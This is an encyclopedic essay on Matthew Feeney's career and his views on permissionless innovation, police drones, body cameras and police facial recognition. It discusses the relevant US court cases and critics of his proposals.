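# Matthew Feeney on AI regulation, facial recognition and police surveillance

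## Who Matthew Feeney is and how he approaches technology policy

Matthew Feeney is a British-American writer on technology policy and civil liberties. He has worked for think tanks in Washington and London and for a British campaign group, and he has written on police drones, facial recognition, encryption, online speech and artificial intelligence (AI). He wants the law to restrain what governments do with new technology and to leave private companies largely free to develop it. Both positions rest on the libertarian premise that the state can force people to do things and a company generally cannot.

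### Career

Feeney earned a BA and an MA in philosophy from the University of Reading in England. According to his Cato Institute staff biography, *Matthew Feeney*, he worked early in his career for the *American Conservative* magazine; the Liberal Democrats, a centrist British party; and the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Before joining Cato, he was assistant editor of Reason.com, the website of the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

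Feeney worked as a policy analyst (Cato Unbound, *Matthew Feeney*) at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington that argues for limited government and free markets. He wrote there about the "sharing economy" of firms such as Uber and Airbnb, and about police drones and body cameras. In the summer of 2018 Cato set up a Project on Emerging Technologies with Feeney as its director and, at first, its only member. Matzko, Feeney and Powell (2018) discussed the new project that October in *Emerging Tech (with Matthew Feeney)*, an episode of a Cato podcast. Its five areas included AI, driverless cars, drones, and data and privacy. Feeney had picked subjects that too few people at Cato were writing about and on which he thought libertarians had something new to contribute. He left out net neutrality and the antitrust cases against large technology companies, which his colleagues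 had already covered. In *Welcome to Building Tomorrow*, another Cato podcast of 2018, he explained that his own research dealt with where civil liberties and new technology meet.

He was still directing the project in July 2021, when he submitted testimony to Congress on police use of facial recognition. By May 2024 he was head of technology and innovation at the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank in London that favours lower taxes and lighter regulation. Margaret Thatcher and Keith Joseph founded it in 1974, and it publishes the comment site CapX. In *Red tape choking UK tech start-ups, argues new CPS report* (2024), a press release for one of Feeney's reports, the think tank blamed slow-moving regulators for driving innovators abroad.

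In 2025 Feeney was advocacy manager at Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against state surveillance and censorship. European Students For Liberty's speaker profile, *Matthew Feeney*, gives him that title, as did his own Bluesky profile in November 2025. He may have left since. Big Brother Watch's *Our team* page did not list him in June 2026, and it gave Jack Coulson as head of advocacy. The group still works on facial recognition, one of Feeney's main subjects. In August 2026 Big Brother Watch (2026) put out statements on a facial recognition trial on the London Underground and on plans for permanent cameras in Oxford Street.

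### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

When Feeney was asked in 2018 what was libertarian about his project, he answered that it began from a "presumption of freedom". He said people who build new things should find themselves "asking for forgiveness more often than they're asking for permission". Writers on technology policy call this permissionless innovation, the principle that the law should allow new technology by default and deal with problems as they appear. Its opposite is the precautionary principle, under which the law restricts a technology until its developers show that it is safe.

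One of Feeney's favourite examples of precaution is the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a man carrying a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a steam vehicle on the road because legislators expected accidents. A legislator who preferred permissionless innovation would have let the vehicle run, left anyone it injured to sue the owner, and written a new rule only if accidents showed the need for one. Feeney acknowledges the risk in this approach. He said that the early years of flight killed many inventors, and that innovation means "mistakes get made and people might get hurt".

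The legal scholar Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*, credited Adam Thierer with the best development of the phrase "permissionless innovation", but added that Vint Cerf, who helped design the basic protocols of the internet, had coined it. Cerf had private obstacles in mind, such as the deals and contracts that might stand between an inventor and a network. Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, used the idea to argue against government regulation and made it the title of a book. The Mercatus Center compares permissionless innovation to a green traffic light and precaution to a red one, and wants United States policy to be close to green.

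Feeney uses the phrase "permissionless innovation" himself, though in 2018, when he called Thierer's book excellent, he mostly spoke of a presumption of freedom. In *Regulating for growth*, a report for the Centre for Policy Studies, Feeney (2024) recommended permissionless innovation as the default for British regulators. He complained that British rules held back such things as drones that spread fertiliser or inspect offshore wind turbines. He proposed that each regulator publish a charter of the harms it exists to prevent, and that every law carry a "best-before date" at which Parliament would scrap or amend it. He told City A.M., which covered the report in *UK 'risks being left behind' as red tape choked tech start-ups*, that entrepreneurs ought to be free to test new products, but that "this is not the world current policy will produce".

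The gap between the two principles depends a good deal on who defines them. Thierer's account, which appears in the California Policy Center's *"Permissionless Innovation" Key to Economic Growth*, defines precaution as holding innovations back "until their developers can prove that they will not cause any harms", which no developer could prove. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, whose white paper features in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, use a milder definition, in which regulators consider possible future harms and act before they are fully certain. They accuse some policymakers in Britain and the United States of making precaution look like hostility to machines. They have a point about the definitions, since a regulator who demands a crash test before a car goes on sale meets their definition of precaution but falls far short of Thierer's.

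Feeney told his hosts in *Emerging Tech* that the bar for government intervention should be high, and that a very high risk of death or serious injury might meet it. For lesser risks he prefers light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law and regulators and adds new rules only for demonstrated harms. For example, some people fear that a neighbour will fly a drone past a bedroom window. Peeping Tom laws already forbid the spying, and the victim can already sue, so Feeney sees little reason for a special law about drones.

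Aaron Ross Powell, one of the hosts, objected that the printing press took a long time to put books in everyone's hands, whereas Facebook reached nearly everyone within a few years, so a legislature that waits for evidence may act too late. "Too late for what?" Feeney replied. He argued that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology (he had found *New York Times* editorials of 1859 against the telegraph), and that it is much easier to describe a danger than to write a rule that would prevent it without blocking useful work. That answer works well against vague alarm, but less well where a specific rule is available and the harm would be hard to undo. The red-flag law does not settle the question, because everyone now knows how the motor car turned out, and Feeney himself warned in the same conversation that hindsight makes past decisions look easy.

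He is more convincing when he discusses losses that nobody records. Amazon tested its delivery drones in England because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, had not cleared such tests in the United States. An agency that keeps drones on the ground can truthfully report very few drone accidents, but it has no figure for the deliveries and inspections that never took place.

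Feeney is more careful about breaking the law than Powell, who has argued that people may break unjust regulations and sometimes ought to. Feeney thinks a firm should feel free to start operating if it reads the rules and honestly concludes that they do not apply to it, as Uber could in some cities by arguing that it was not a taxi company. But he would not tell a business to break the law deliberately and hope for good lawyers. He borrows a distinction from Thierer here, between technologies "born free", which no regulator yet covers, and those "born captive". Drones were born captive because the FAA counts them as aircraft.

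### Companies, police and the power to coerce

The other half of Feeney's approach concerns the state. Powell asked him whether libertarians should worry about smart devices that fill a home with sensors and send the data to large companies. Feeney said they should, but that he worried more about government because "Amazon and Google can't arrest me or put me in a cage". People can also stop using a company's products, while they can't switch to a different police force. Feeney said, for example, that people can replace Gmail with ProtonMail and Google's search engine with DuckDuckGo, though the alternatives are less convenient, and he had no objection to others choosing differently.

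This leads him to wait for evidence of harm before regulating private firms, but to want limits on the police in place before the equipment spreads. In the conversation where he warned legislators against writing rules for "imaginary threats", he also described a paper in which he had proposed limits on government drones to prepare for a time when they would be common. His approach to the police comes close to the precautionary principle, though he does not call it that.

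Another reason he wants early limits is that surveillance can do damage even when nobody is arrested. In *Welcome to Building Tomorrow*, he recalled surveys taken after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American intelligence agencies, in which some people said they no longer discussed their private lives as they used to. He noted that they had begun to censor themselves rather than take up encryption. He still accepts that the police have legitimate work to do, and told his more enthusiastic colleagues that strong encryption would make some serious crimes harder to investigate, a tradeoff he thought worth making.

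The weak point in the distinction, which Powell raised at once, is that the government may later obtain whatever Amazon collects, by subpoena, warrant or hacking. Feeney conceded that a company can do little when officials arrive with a valid court order, and concluded that the law should concentrate on government access. That answer is coherent, but it leaves private collection untouched. It also suits a company's customers better than the people affected by a firm such as Clearview AI, which lets police forces and federal agencies search billions of photographs from social media. Most of the people in those photographs never chose to deal with Clearview.

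Big Brother Watch places more emphasis on companies than Feeney did in 2018, when he treated them as clearly secondary to the state. One of its legal officers works on both private and state use of facial recognition, and its chair, the Liberal Democrat peer Paul Strasburger, regards the group as a defender against intrusion "whether by the State or by large companies and technology giants". It would therefore be a mistake to read the group's positions into Feeney's 2018 remarks.

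### The Fourth Amendment

American constitutional law contains a version of Feeney's distinction. The Fourth Amendment bars "unreasonable searches and seizures" only by the government, so a police officer who films a suspect might violate it, but a shopkeeper who films customers all day cannot.

Whether the officer does so depends on what counts as a search. US courts mostly apply the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test, which comes from *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 Supreme Court case. FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded a gambler's calls without a warrant. The Court ruled against them, and Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion set out the test that later courts adopted. The person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. If both conditions hold,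 the government has carried out a search and usually needs a warrant. A judge grants one on probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

If either condition fails, there was no search and the amendment gives no protection. People generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they knowingly expose to public view, including their faces on the street. Under the third-party doctrine, they also lose much of their protection for information they give to someone else, such as a bank or telephone company. Judges made these rules for officers who watched with their own eyes and asked for paper records one at a time. Feeney finds the Supreme Court's decisions on aerial surveillance unsatisfying. He often looks to legislatures instead, because states may protect privacy more strictly than the Court requires, and some have done so.

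Britain has no equivalent of the Fourth Amendment. Police there work under human rights and data protection law, and the British debate is about whether those general laws are enough.

### Facial recognition and its two police uses

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify someone or confirm who they are. The program reduces each face to a set of measurements and scores how closely two sets match, and the operator decides how high a score must be to count as a match. A passport gate uses it to confirm that a traveller is the person in the passport. Police mostly use it to find out who someone is.

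To search stored photographs, an investigator takes a picture of an unknown person, such as a burglar filmed by a shop's security camera, and runs it against a library of known faces. The software returns the most likely matches, and the investigator follows them up. In live facial recognition, a camera films passers-by and the software compares every face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a face matches, the software alerts nearby officers so they can stop that person.

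The burden on innocent people differs accordingly. Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past with a watchlist, even if that list holds only a few hundred suspects. A stored-photograph search begins with one face, but the library may contain pictures of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, for instance from driving licences. Rules for live systems therefore must specify where the police may set up cameras and whom they may put on a watchlist. For stored photographs, the main question is whose pictures the police may search, and Feeney concentrated on that question in his 2021 testimony.

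He told the members of Congress that legislation could "address the most worrying uses of facial recognition technology without hampering innovation". He wanted to preserve private uses such as shorter ticket queues, payments and help for people with poor sight. He thought strict limits on the police would help the companies that develop such products, because they could build their systems without fearing that pictures of their customers would end up in a police search.

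## Police drones and body cameras

Feeney had worked out similar limits for drones more than four years before that testimony. In *Surveillance Takes Wing*, Feeney (2016) argued that police should have drones, but that legislatures would have to restrict them because Supreme Court decisions gave people on the ground very little protection.

Feeney accepts many police uses of drones. In the Cato Institute paper, he approved of using them to search for missing people, suspects and accident victims, and to inspect a toxic spill or a house where an armed man has barricaded himself. Drones cover rough ground faster than officers on foot and spare officers some of the danger.

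Feeney worries about filming that never stops. ARGUS-IS, a military camera system, could film up to 25 square kilometres at once and show details six inches across from 20,000 feet. Feeney acknowledged that local police were unlikely to afford it, but Persistent Surveillance Systems was already offering a cruder version for about $1,500 to $2,000 an hour. Its cameras flew on crewed planes and showed each person as a single pixel, which is still enough to follow someone from place to place. In 2014, the police chief of Dayton, Ohio, said of the system that he wanted people "to be worried that we're watching".

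### What the Supreme Court allows from the air

In September 1982 police in Santa Clara, California, received an anonymous tip that Dante Ciraolo was growing marijuana behind his house. A 6-foot outer fence and a 10-foot inner fence blocked the view from the ground, so two officers flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet and recognised the plants. They got a warrant based on what they had seen and seized 73 plants. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the flight was not a search. The majority reasoned that anyone flying over could have seen the same thing, so Ciraolo's expectation of privacy was unreasonable.

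Three years later, in *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Supreme Court extended this to a helicopter at 400 feet. A sheriff's officer had circled over a greenhouse with two roof panels missing and seen what he thought was marijuana. Four justices thought it was enough that any member of the public could legally have flown there. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, asked instead whether people regularly fly at that height, and suggested that below 400 feet they might not.

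Feeney objected that the reasonable-expectation test is circular, because what people can reasonably expect depends on what the courts have already allowed. He also thought drones had made the facts of the old cases outdated. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Riley*, had imagined a silent helicopter that could hover over a courtyard and reveal what books people were reading. Feeney commented that police could now buy something very similar.

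Feeney found some encouragement in two other decisions. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, but suggested that using equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellites, might require one. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks and collected more than 2,000 pages of data. All nine justices called this a search, five because officers had physically attached the device to the car and four because of how long the tracking lasted.

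Concern about prolonged tracking leads to the mosaic theory, a legal theory that many observations can together amount to a search even if none does alone. Feeney gave the example of a married man who buys flowers, picks up a young woman, drives with her to a motel and goes home in the morning. Passers-by could see each of these things, but only someone who watched them all would learn of the affair. Feeney saw the theory's appeal but doubted that judges could say when observations add up to a search. Justice Samuel Alito had written that four weeks of tracking was plainly too long, and Feeney asked why the limit should not be three weeks, 12 days or "40.3 hours". He concluded that legislators should write the rules, as Alito had recommended in a later case.

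### The rules he proposes for police drones

Feeney's main proposal is to require police to get a warrant for drone surveillance, but not for rescues. He named twelve states that already had warrant laws. He described a bill passed by Oklahoma's House of Representatives that would also require officers to show that other methods cost too much or put someone in danger. He hoped warrants would stop departments from flying drones up and down the streets like patrol cars.

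Feeney would ban all weapons on police drones, including nonlethal ones. He pointed out that Tasers had killed dozens of people in 2015, and that an armed drone might crash or a hacker might take control of it. Paul Fitzgerald, the police chief of Berlin, Connecticut, had argued that officers might need armed drones to stop a private drone carrying a bomb, though he admitted this was far-fetched. Feeney replied that signal jammers and net guns could deal with such a drone, but noted that lawmakers had not yet settled whether those tools were legal.

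Biometric software identifies people by features such as faces, irises or ears. Feeney would let police run it on drone footage only in investigations of violent crime, and only against a database of people convicted of violent crimes. That would keep innocent people's data away from the police, but the software could not identify a murderer with no record. He would allow thermal cameras, which show body heat, only with a warrant or to look for a suspect or missing person. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court had already required a warrant for scanning a house with a thermal camera.

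Departments would delete most footage after 90 days but keep footage of arrests, searches and uses of force for perhaps three years. Journalists and other members of the public could request footage of an arrest, but would need the subject's permission to see any place where that person expected privacy. Each department would also have to publish how many drones it had, what it used them for and how long they flew.

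### A drone over a fenced garden

Suppose police receive an anonymous tip that someone is growing marijuana behind a 10-foot fence, and an officer flies a drone with an ordinary camera at 200 feet.

Under *Ciraolo* and *Riley*, the officer could have looked from a plane at 1,000 feet or a helicopter at 400 feet without a warrant. The law is less certain at 200 feet because of O'Connor's doubts. American rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so hobbyists and businesses fly them there. The more private drones fly over people's houses, the weaker the householder's claim becomes under O'Connor's test. Feeney wants more private drones, so he has a particular reason not to leave the garden's privacy to the courts.

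Under Feeney's rules, the officer would need a warrant before flying over the garden, and an anonymous tip would rarely be enough to get one. The Santa Clara police used their flight to establish probable cause after such a tip, but Feeney would require them to find the evidence another way. Even with a warrant, they could not use facial recognition on people in the garden, because growing marijuana is not a violent crime. The department would keep footage of the search for about three years and would not release it to a curious neighbour. If the police had flown the drone over the garden while looking for a lost child, they would not have needed a warrant, and the department would delete the footage after 90 days.

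### Whether drones need their own warrant rule

Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University who co-founded the drone company AirMap, thinks laws requiring warrants for police drones are the wrong approach. When he wrote Brookings' *Drones and aerial surveillance* in 2014, eleven of the thirteen states that regulated police drones required a warrant. McNeal (2015), in *Drones and the Future of Aerial Surveillance*, called a warrant-based approach tied to one technology "unworkable, counterproductive", and suggested that drones might even protect privacy better than crewed aircraft. He proposed letting landowners keep aircraft out of the air just above their property, limiting how long police may watch people, and controlling who keeps and accesses the footage. In an article on public agencies' drones, he also argued for flexibility, writing that the courts already had settled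 law on aerial surveillance and that warrant rules would hinder both police work and local governments' other uses of drones.

Feeney correctly answered that McNeal's exclusion zone, which would reach up to 350 feet, would not have helped Ciraolo or Riley, because the officers flew higher. Feeney's own rules would not have helped them either, because his warrant rule covers only drones and police observed both men's property from crewed aircraft. McNeal is right that it makes little sense to require a warrant for a drone and none for a helicopter with the same camera. But Feeney's rule would stop a drone from making one quick pass over the garden at 375 feet, which McNeal's height limit and a limit on prolonged watching would both allow. A legislature could adopt both sets of rules, and Feeney and McNeal already agree on controlling stored footage and making police account for their flights.

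### Commercial drones

Feeney edited the Cato Institute's *Eyes to the Sky* (2021), a collection of essays on how to protect privacy while letting a drone industry grow. According to the *Cato Policy Report* (2021), the lawyer Sara Baxenberg wrote that federal regulators struggle to keep up with the technology, partly because Americans have little tolerance for air accidents. Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked who owns the air over private land. Federal regulators traditionally controlled the space where aircraft could safely fly, which usually meant above 500 feet. Since a drone can fly safely a few feet up, the same reasoning could extend federal authority almost to the ground and displace state property law.

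Another contributor, Jake Laperruque of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, proposed rules for police drones that are stricter than Feeney's in one respect. Besides getting a warrant, officers would have to try less invasive methods first, limit what they recorded of people not covered by the warrant, and explain to the judge why they needed as much surveillance as they asked for.

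For private drones, Feeney relies on existing law, as in his example of the neighbour at the bedroom window. When he discussed the book on the podcast TSOE, the hosts recorded in their notes the view that the common law of trespass and nuisance is a property owner's best defence against drones. Under a warrant law, by contrast, police would need a judge's approval before flying a drone. Such a law does not cover video that a delivery company's drone happens to take, so the problem of police obtaining what companies collect arises here too.

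### Courts, states and emergency calls since 2016

The Supreme Court moved towards the mosaic theory in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's mobile phone companies without a warrant. The Court held 5–4 that this was a search, even though the companies held the records and the suspect had mostly moved in public. Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow and said it did not affect ordinary security cameras.

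A Baltimore case soon tested how far *Carpenter* went. Feeney had noted in 2016 that the city's police had secretly tried out planes from Persistent Surveillance Systems, and in 2020 they brought the planes back openly for a six-month pilot. The planes filmed an estimated 90 per cent of the city for about 12 hours a day, according to Lauren Yu of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by 8–7 that police carried out a search when they used the data, because they could infer so much from the whole of a person's movements. Judge Paul Niemeyer, who dissented, called the ruling "the most stunning example of judicial overreach" he had seen in 31 years on the court, the Maryland bar association MSBA reported in *Maybe City's Soaring Crime Rates Don't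 Justify Constant Aerial Surveillance After All*.

The Baltimore ruling supports Feeney's fears about constant filming, and it came from a court rather than a legislature. But it doesn't protect a fenced garden from being viewed on a single short flight, because one such flight does not reveal the pattern of anyone's life. Alaska's Supreme Court addressed that problem in 2024, when it held that the state constitution required troopers to get a warrant before photographing a greenhouse from a plane with a zoom lens.

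By Laperruque's count, the number of states with warrant laws for police drones had risen to 18 by 2021. But in 2023 Illinois, one of the states Feeney had named, loosened its law to let police fly drones over parades and other public events.

Feeney's rules are harder to apply to drones sent to emergency calls. Police in Chula Vista, California, began launching drones in response to 911 calls in 2018, and many more departments followed, especially after the Federal Aviation Administration made permission easier to get in 2025. A drone can arrive before a patrol car and show officers that a man reported to have a gun is holding a cigarette lighter. Police have a strong case for flexibility here because no judge could issue a warrant in time. Feeney accepts drones in dangerous situations, and a drone sent to a call is not on patrol. But if it films every garden on the way, the people below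 may not notice much difference. A rule that kept the camera from recording until the drone arrived would fit his approach without hindering the police much.

The wider trend is the opposite of what Feeney wanted. The ACLU's *Drones for Them Not Us* (2026) described growing government aerial surveillance and new limits on private drone flights. The ACLU accepted that some drones are dangerous but complained that many officials treat being photographed as a threat comparable to violence.

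### Body cameras

Body cameras appealed to Feeney because they record the police as well as the public. In the Cato Institute's *Watching the Watchmen* (2015), he recommended them as one part of police reform, provided that departments adopted rules to protect the people filmed.

Feeney would require officers to record emergency calls, traffic stops, arrests, searches and detentions, but not their whole shift. They would have to turn on their body cameras whenever they reasonably suspected that one of these incidents was about to happen, and keep recording until it ended. They could leave the camera off in schools, when talking to informants and during casual conversation. In hospitals and rape treatment centres, they would record only if they were answering an emergency call or detaining someone.

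Feeney adapted his proposal for storing and releasing video from a scheme by Jay Stanley of the ACLU. Departments would flag any recording of an arrest, a detention, a use of force or an incident that led to a complaint, and anyone who appeared in a video could also have it flagged. Departments would keep flagged video for longer and release it on request if the officer had filmed in a public place. Only the people in an unflagged video would have access to it, and departments would ideally delete it within a month. If people had more than a month to file a complaint, departments would keep unflagged video until the deadline, which in Maryland was 90 days for complaints of excessive force.

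The time needed to edit footage was one reason for limiting what departments release. Staff in Mesa, Arizona, spent 30.5 hours blurring and editing three videos, each between one and two hours long.

Feeney would exempt police video recorded inside a home from public requests. The person filmed, or the next of kin, could obtain it and decide whether to publish it. This protects a family's privacy and lets the victim of a violent raid expose the officers. It works less well when the people in the house disagree about publishing. After a domestic violence call, for example, the attacker and the victim may both appear in the video, and Feeney did not explain whose decision would count.

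Feeney's firmest rule would forbid officers who have used force to watch the video before filing their report. Most police executives whom the Police Executive Research Forum consulted in 2014 wanted officers to be allowed to watch it first. Ron Miller, then police chief of Topeka, Kansas, worried that an officer who honestly mistook a phone for a gun would look like a liar once the video came out. Feeney replied that the law judges force partly by what the officer believed at the time, and that nobody can recover that belief once the officer has seen the video. He added that police do not let civilian witnesses watch the video first. Feeney has the better argument, because his rule would still let an officer watch the video after filing the report and then add a statement explaining the mistake.

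Feeney did not want the federal government to use money to shape local policy, but he thought any federal grants for police cameras should depend on good rules. Feeney (2015) argued for this condition in *Public must be allowed to watch watchmen*, when the Justice Department gave 72 police agencies $23.2 million for cameras. He later complained in the Cato Institute's *Body Camera Policies Leave a Lot to Be Desired* that Los Angeles police had won $1 million even though they required officers to view the video before making a statement about a fatal use of force.

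### Whether cameras change police behaviour

The best evidence Feeney had in 2015 came from Rialto, California. Barak Ariel and Alex Sutherland of Cambridge University and William Farrar, Rialto's police chief, ran a year-long trial with 54 officers. They randomly assigned officers to wear body cameras on 489 shifts and to go without them on 499. The officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without them.

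That difference is large, but it is based on only 25 incidents. If cameras had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The same officers also worked both kinds of shift, so habits they formed with the camera on may have carried over to shifts without it. Feeney called the result "reassuring, if hardly conclusive", and noted that Farrar had been making other reforms at about the same time.

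Results from Mesa looked even better in percentage terms. Complaints about the use of force fell by 75 per cent among officers with cameras, but only from four to one. The trial's more useful finding is that officers used the cameras 42 per cent less when the department let them decide when to record. This supports Feeney's preference for fixed rules.

A much larger trial in Washington, DC, later had a different result. In *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017), David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock compared 1,189 officers randomly assigned cameras with 1,035 who had none. They found no statistically significant difference in the use of force or in complaints from the public. Officers without cameras often worked alongside colleagues who had them, which may have hidden some effect. Even so, the Washington trial is much better evidence than the Rialto one,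 and it makes Feeney's hope that cameras would improve officers' behavior less plausible.

His other argument, that video provides evidence after something has gone wrong, does not depend on these trials. In July 2015 Ray Tensing, a University of Cincinnati police officer, shot and killed Samuel DuBose during a traffic stop and said that DuBose's car had dragged him. Tensing's body camera showed that it had not, and prosecutors charged him with murder. But two juries failed to reach a verdict, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2017.

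## Police use of facial recognition

Feeney supported body cameras but worried that police would connect them to facial recognition and identify everyone an officer walked past. In an early article for the *Washington Examiner*, Feeney wrote that it would be "a cruel irony" if criminal justice reform led to more indiscriminate surveillance.

Feeney set out conditions for police use of facial recognition in "Should Police Facial Recognition Be Banned?", a Cato blog post of 13 May 2019. The next day San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other officials from using the technology. FEE, a libertarian educational foundation, reprinted the post as *Should Police Be Able to Use Facial Recognition Technology?* (2019). Feeney called his list of conditions "in-progress" and changed parts of it in later articles and in his 2021 testimony to Congress.

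### The safeguards he asks for

In 2019 Feeney wanted to ban real-time identification and limit police to searching recordings. He feared that people would stay away from protests, religious services, gun shows and abortion clinics if officers could identify everyone there. Real-time identification appealed to Daniel Zehnder, who had managed the Las Vegas police's body cameras. Feeney quoted him as saying that it would be "huge" to walk down a street and learn from the camera that a passer-by was wanted for burglary.

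Feeney also wanted to limit whose pictures police may search. The library they search would hold only people with outstanding warrants for violent crimes, and police could add someone only if they had probable cause to believe the person had committed one. Relatives could add pictures of missing people and have them removed promptly. He proposed this limit because police could already search the faces of people who were not suspected of any crime. Researchers at Georgetown University had found that half of American adults were in a police facial recognition network, and that at least 26 states allowed searches of driving licence photographs and similar pictures. In his testimony, Feeney used the researchers' name for this, the "perpetual lineup", and said that police should regularly purge irrelevant data. Companies could still train their software on other people's pictures, because his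 limit covers only the library that police search.

He would also bar police from using Clearview AI's social media photographs. Clearview's defenders pointed out that its software had helped to identify sexually abused children. In *Facial recognition technology is getting out of control*, Feeney (2020) replied that police need a judge's order to use wiretaps, which also catch serious criminals. The comparison is good, but none of his lists requires a judge's order before a facial recognition search, even though a warrant is his main demand for drones.

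Feeney argued that anyone should be able to inspect the software's source code and the data used to build it, which he thought would help outsiders find racial bias. This makes sense for the code, but the data consist largely of photographs of faces, and a police supplier that published them would give anyone material to build another Clearview. Feeney did not address this problem in the post or the testimony. Letting independent testers examine the data privately would avoid most of it.

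Before using the software, police would have to tell the public what they planned and allow time for comment. The testimony suggested six months. Feeney's reason was that departments often acquire surveillance equipment in secret, as Baltimore's police did with their planes.

His last condition is that police wait until the software reaches "at least a 95 percent identity confidence threshold", the score that counts as a match, for people of every race, sex and age. In a 2018 test by the ACLU, Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with arrest photographs. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a threshold of 80 per cent instead of the 95 the company recommended. A higher threshold reduces false matches but also misses more real ones. A 95 per cent threshold does not mean that 95 out of 100 matches are correct, because that also depends on how many faces police search and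 whether the suspect is in the library.

Unlike the 2019 post, Feeney's testimony allows the library to include people wanted for "other serious crimes", a phrase he had already used in the Clearview article and did not define. The testimony also leaves out the post's ban on real-time identification. Without that ban, his other rules would let police scan a crowd for anyone wanted for a serious crime, which is much of what British police now do. He probably had not changed his mind, since he included the ban again in a 2022 post that the Washington Examiner republished as *Regulate facial recognition, don't ban it*.

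### A suspect filmed at a protest

Suppose a man at a march in an American city throws a brick and fractures a bystander's skull. Someone films him on a phone, and his face is clear.

Under Feeney's rules, the police could run a facial recognition search for the man in the recording only after consulting the public, opening the software to inspection and showing that it met the threshold. Detectives could then compare his face with those of people wanted for violent or other serious crimes. If another town's police already wanted him for robbery, they might learn his name.

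If he were not wanted for anything, the search would fail. Detectives could not search driving licence photos or Clearview, so they would have to question witnesses or publish his picture. Once they had identified him and obtained a warrant, they could add his photograph to the library and look for him in other recordings. But they could not connect the library to live cameras at next week's march and wait for him to appear.

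Detectives might also want to identify everyone who stood near him, perhaps to find witnesses. The library would identify only people police already wanted. But Feeney's lists do not limit whose faces police may search for or how serious the crime under investigation must be. The day after the march, a department could run every face in the recording through the library and arrest anyone with a warrant. This might discourage people from marching even though the identification would not happen in real time. Feeney's earlier drone proposal closed this gap by allowing biometric searches only in investigations of violent crime, and he could have kept that rule.

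The example also shows how little use police would get from the software under Feeney's conditions. A search of old footage works best with a large library, which he would shrink. A short list of wanted people is most useful to officers watching a live crowd, but he would forbid using the software that way. He admitted in 2019 that his conditions might make police facial recognition "very rare or perhaps even nonexistent", and said he was willing to accept that.

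### Face scans at airports

In 2018, Washington Dulles airport introduced face scans in place of boarding passes. Each scan took less than a second. Feeney argued in *Giving TSA facial-recognition software isn't worth a faster security line* (2018) that facial recognition "should be kept far away from airports".

Feeney compared faces with fingerprints and DNA, which police generally collect only from volunteers or during an investigation. But at least 80 per cent of the pictures available to the FBI's facial recognition unit were unrelated to any investigation. People also can't easily hide their faces, and someone who wears a mask to avoid a camera will attract attention.

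Customs and Border Protection, the agency responsible for the scans, promised to delete Americans' pictures almost immediately. Feeney replied that no law required it to keep that promise, and that after a terrorist attack the agency would probably keep more pictures and share them with other agencies. Only American citizens could refuse the scan. His answer to people who say they have nothing to hide was that nobody knows whom the government will choose to watch in a few years.

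The weakness of this argument is that the government already has an international traveller's passport photograph and flight details, so it learns little from the scan. Feeney's case depends on what officials might do with the equipment later. He would not accept that kind of reasoning against a private company's product, but travellers, unlike a company's customers, cannot choose a different border agency.

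### Regulation or a ban

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, argued for a complete ban on facial recognition in a 2018 Medium essay. They called it "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented", a description that *Reason* later endorsed. They pointed out that cameras were already everywhere and that governments and companies already held named photographs of most people. They did not trust rules to contain the technology, because they expected people to get used to each new use and then accept the next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also wants police to stop using it. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restated the group's view that the technology is too dangerous for police to use, even if it is accurate.

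Feeney agrees about the danger but thinks rules could preserve some good uses, such as finding lost children, adults with dementia and violent suspects. Bala and Watney (2019) took the same side in the Brookings article *What are the proper limits on police use of facial recognition?* They objected to bans with no required review and recommended Feeney's conditions, including the one against real-time use.

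However, Feeney thought San Francisco's ban was appropriate "given the current state of affairs", since the city had no adequate rules. Adam Thierer, whose ideas about innovation Feeney largely shares, suggested that the ban might be part of a "technopanic", according to *Reason*'s *Are We Seeing Early Signs of a Facial Recognition Technopanic?*. Feeney could accept the ban and still favor permissionless innovation because the ban applied to the city government and not to private companies.

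Feeney's best evidence against bans came from Virginia, which passed a strict one in 2021 and voted to lift it a year later. Other places were planning similar reversals because they feared rising violent crime. Feeney wrote that Virginia's legislators had accepted "a false choice" between a ban and unchecked use. That was unfair, because their 2022 law forbade police to track people in public in real time and required software that scored at least 98 per cent in federal accuracy tests.

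Virginia's example shows that a ban may not last, but the fear of crime that ended the ban could also weaken Feeney's rules. Legislators could, for example, add burglary and then shoplifting to the "other serious crimes". A ban is also easier to enforce, since any facial recognition search by police would violate it. Feeney's rules are better in principle if a legislature will adopt all of them and keep them. Until then he is willing to accept a ban, so he disagrees with Hartzog and Selinger mainly about what should happen afterwards.

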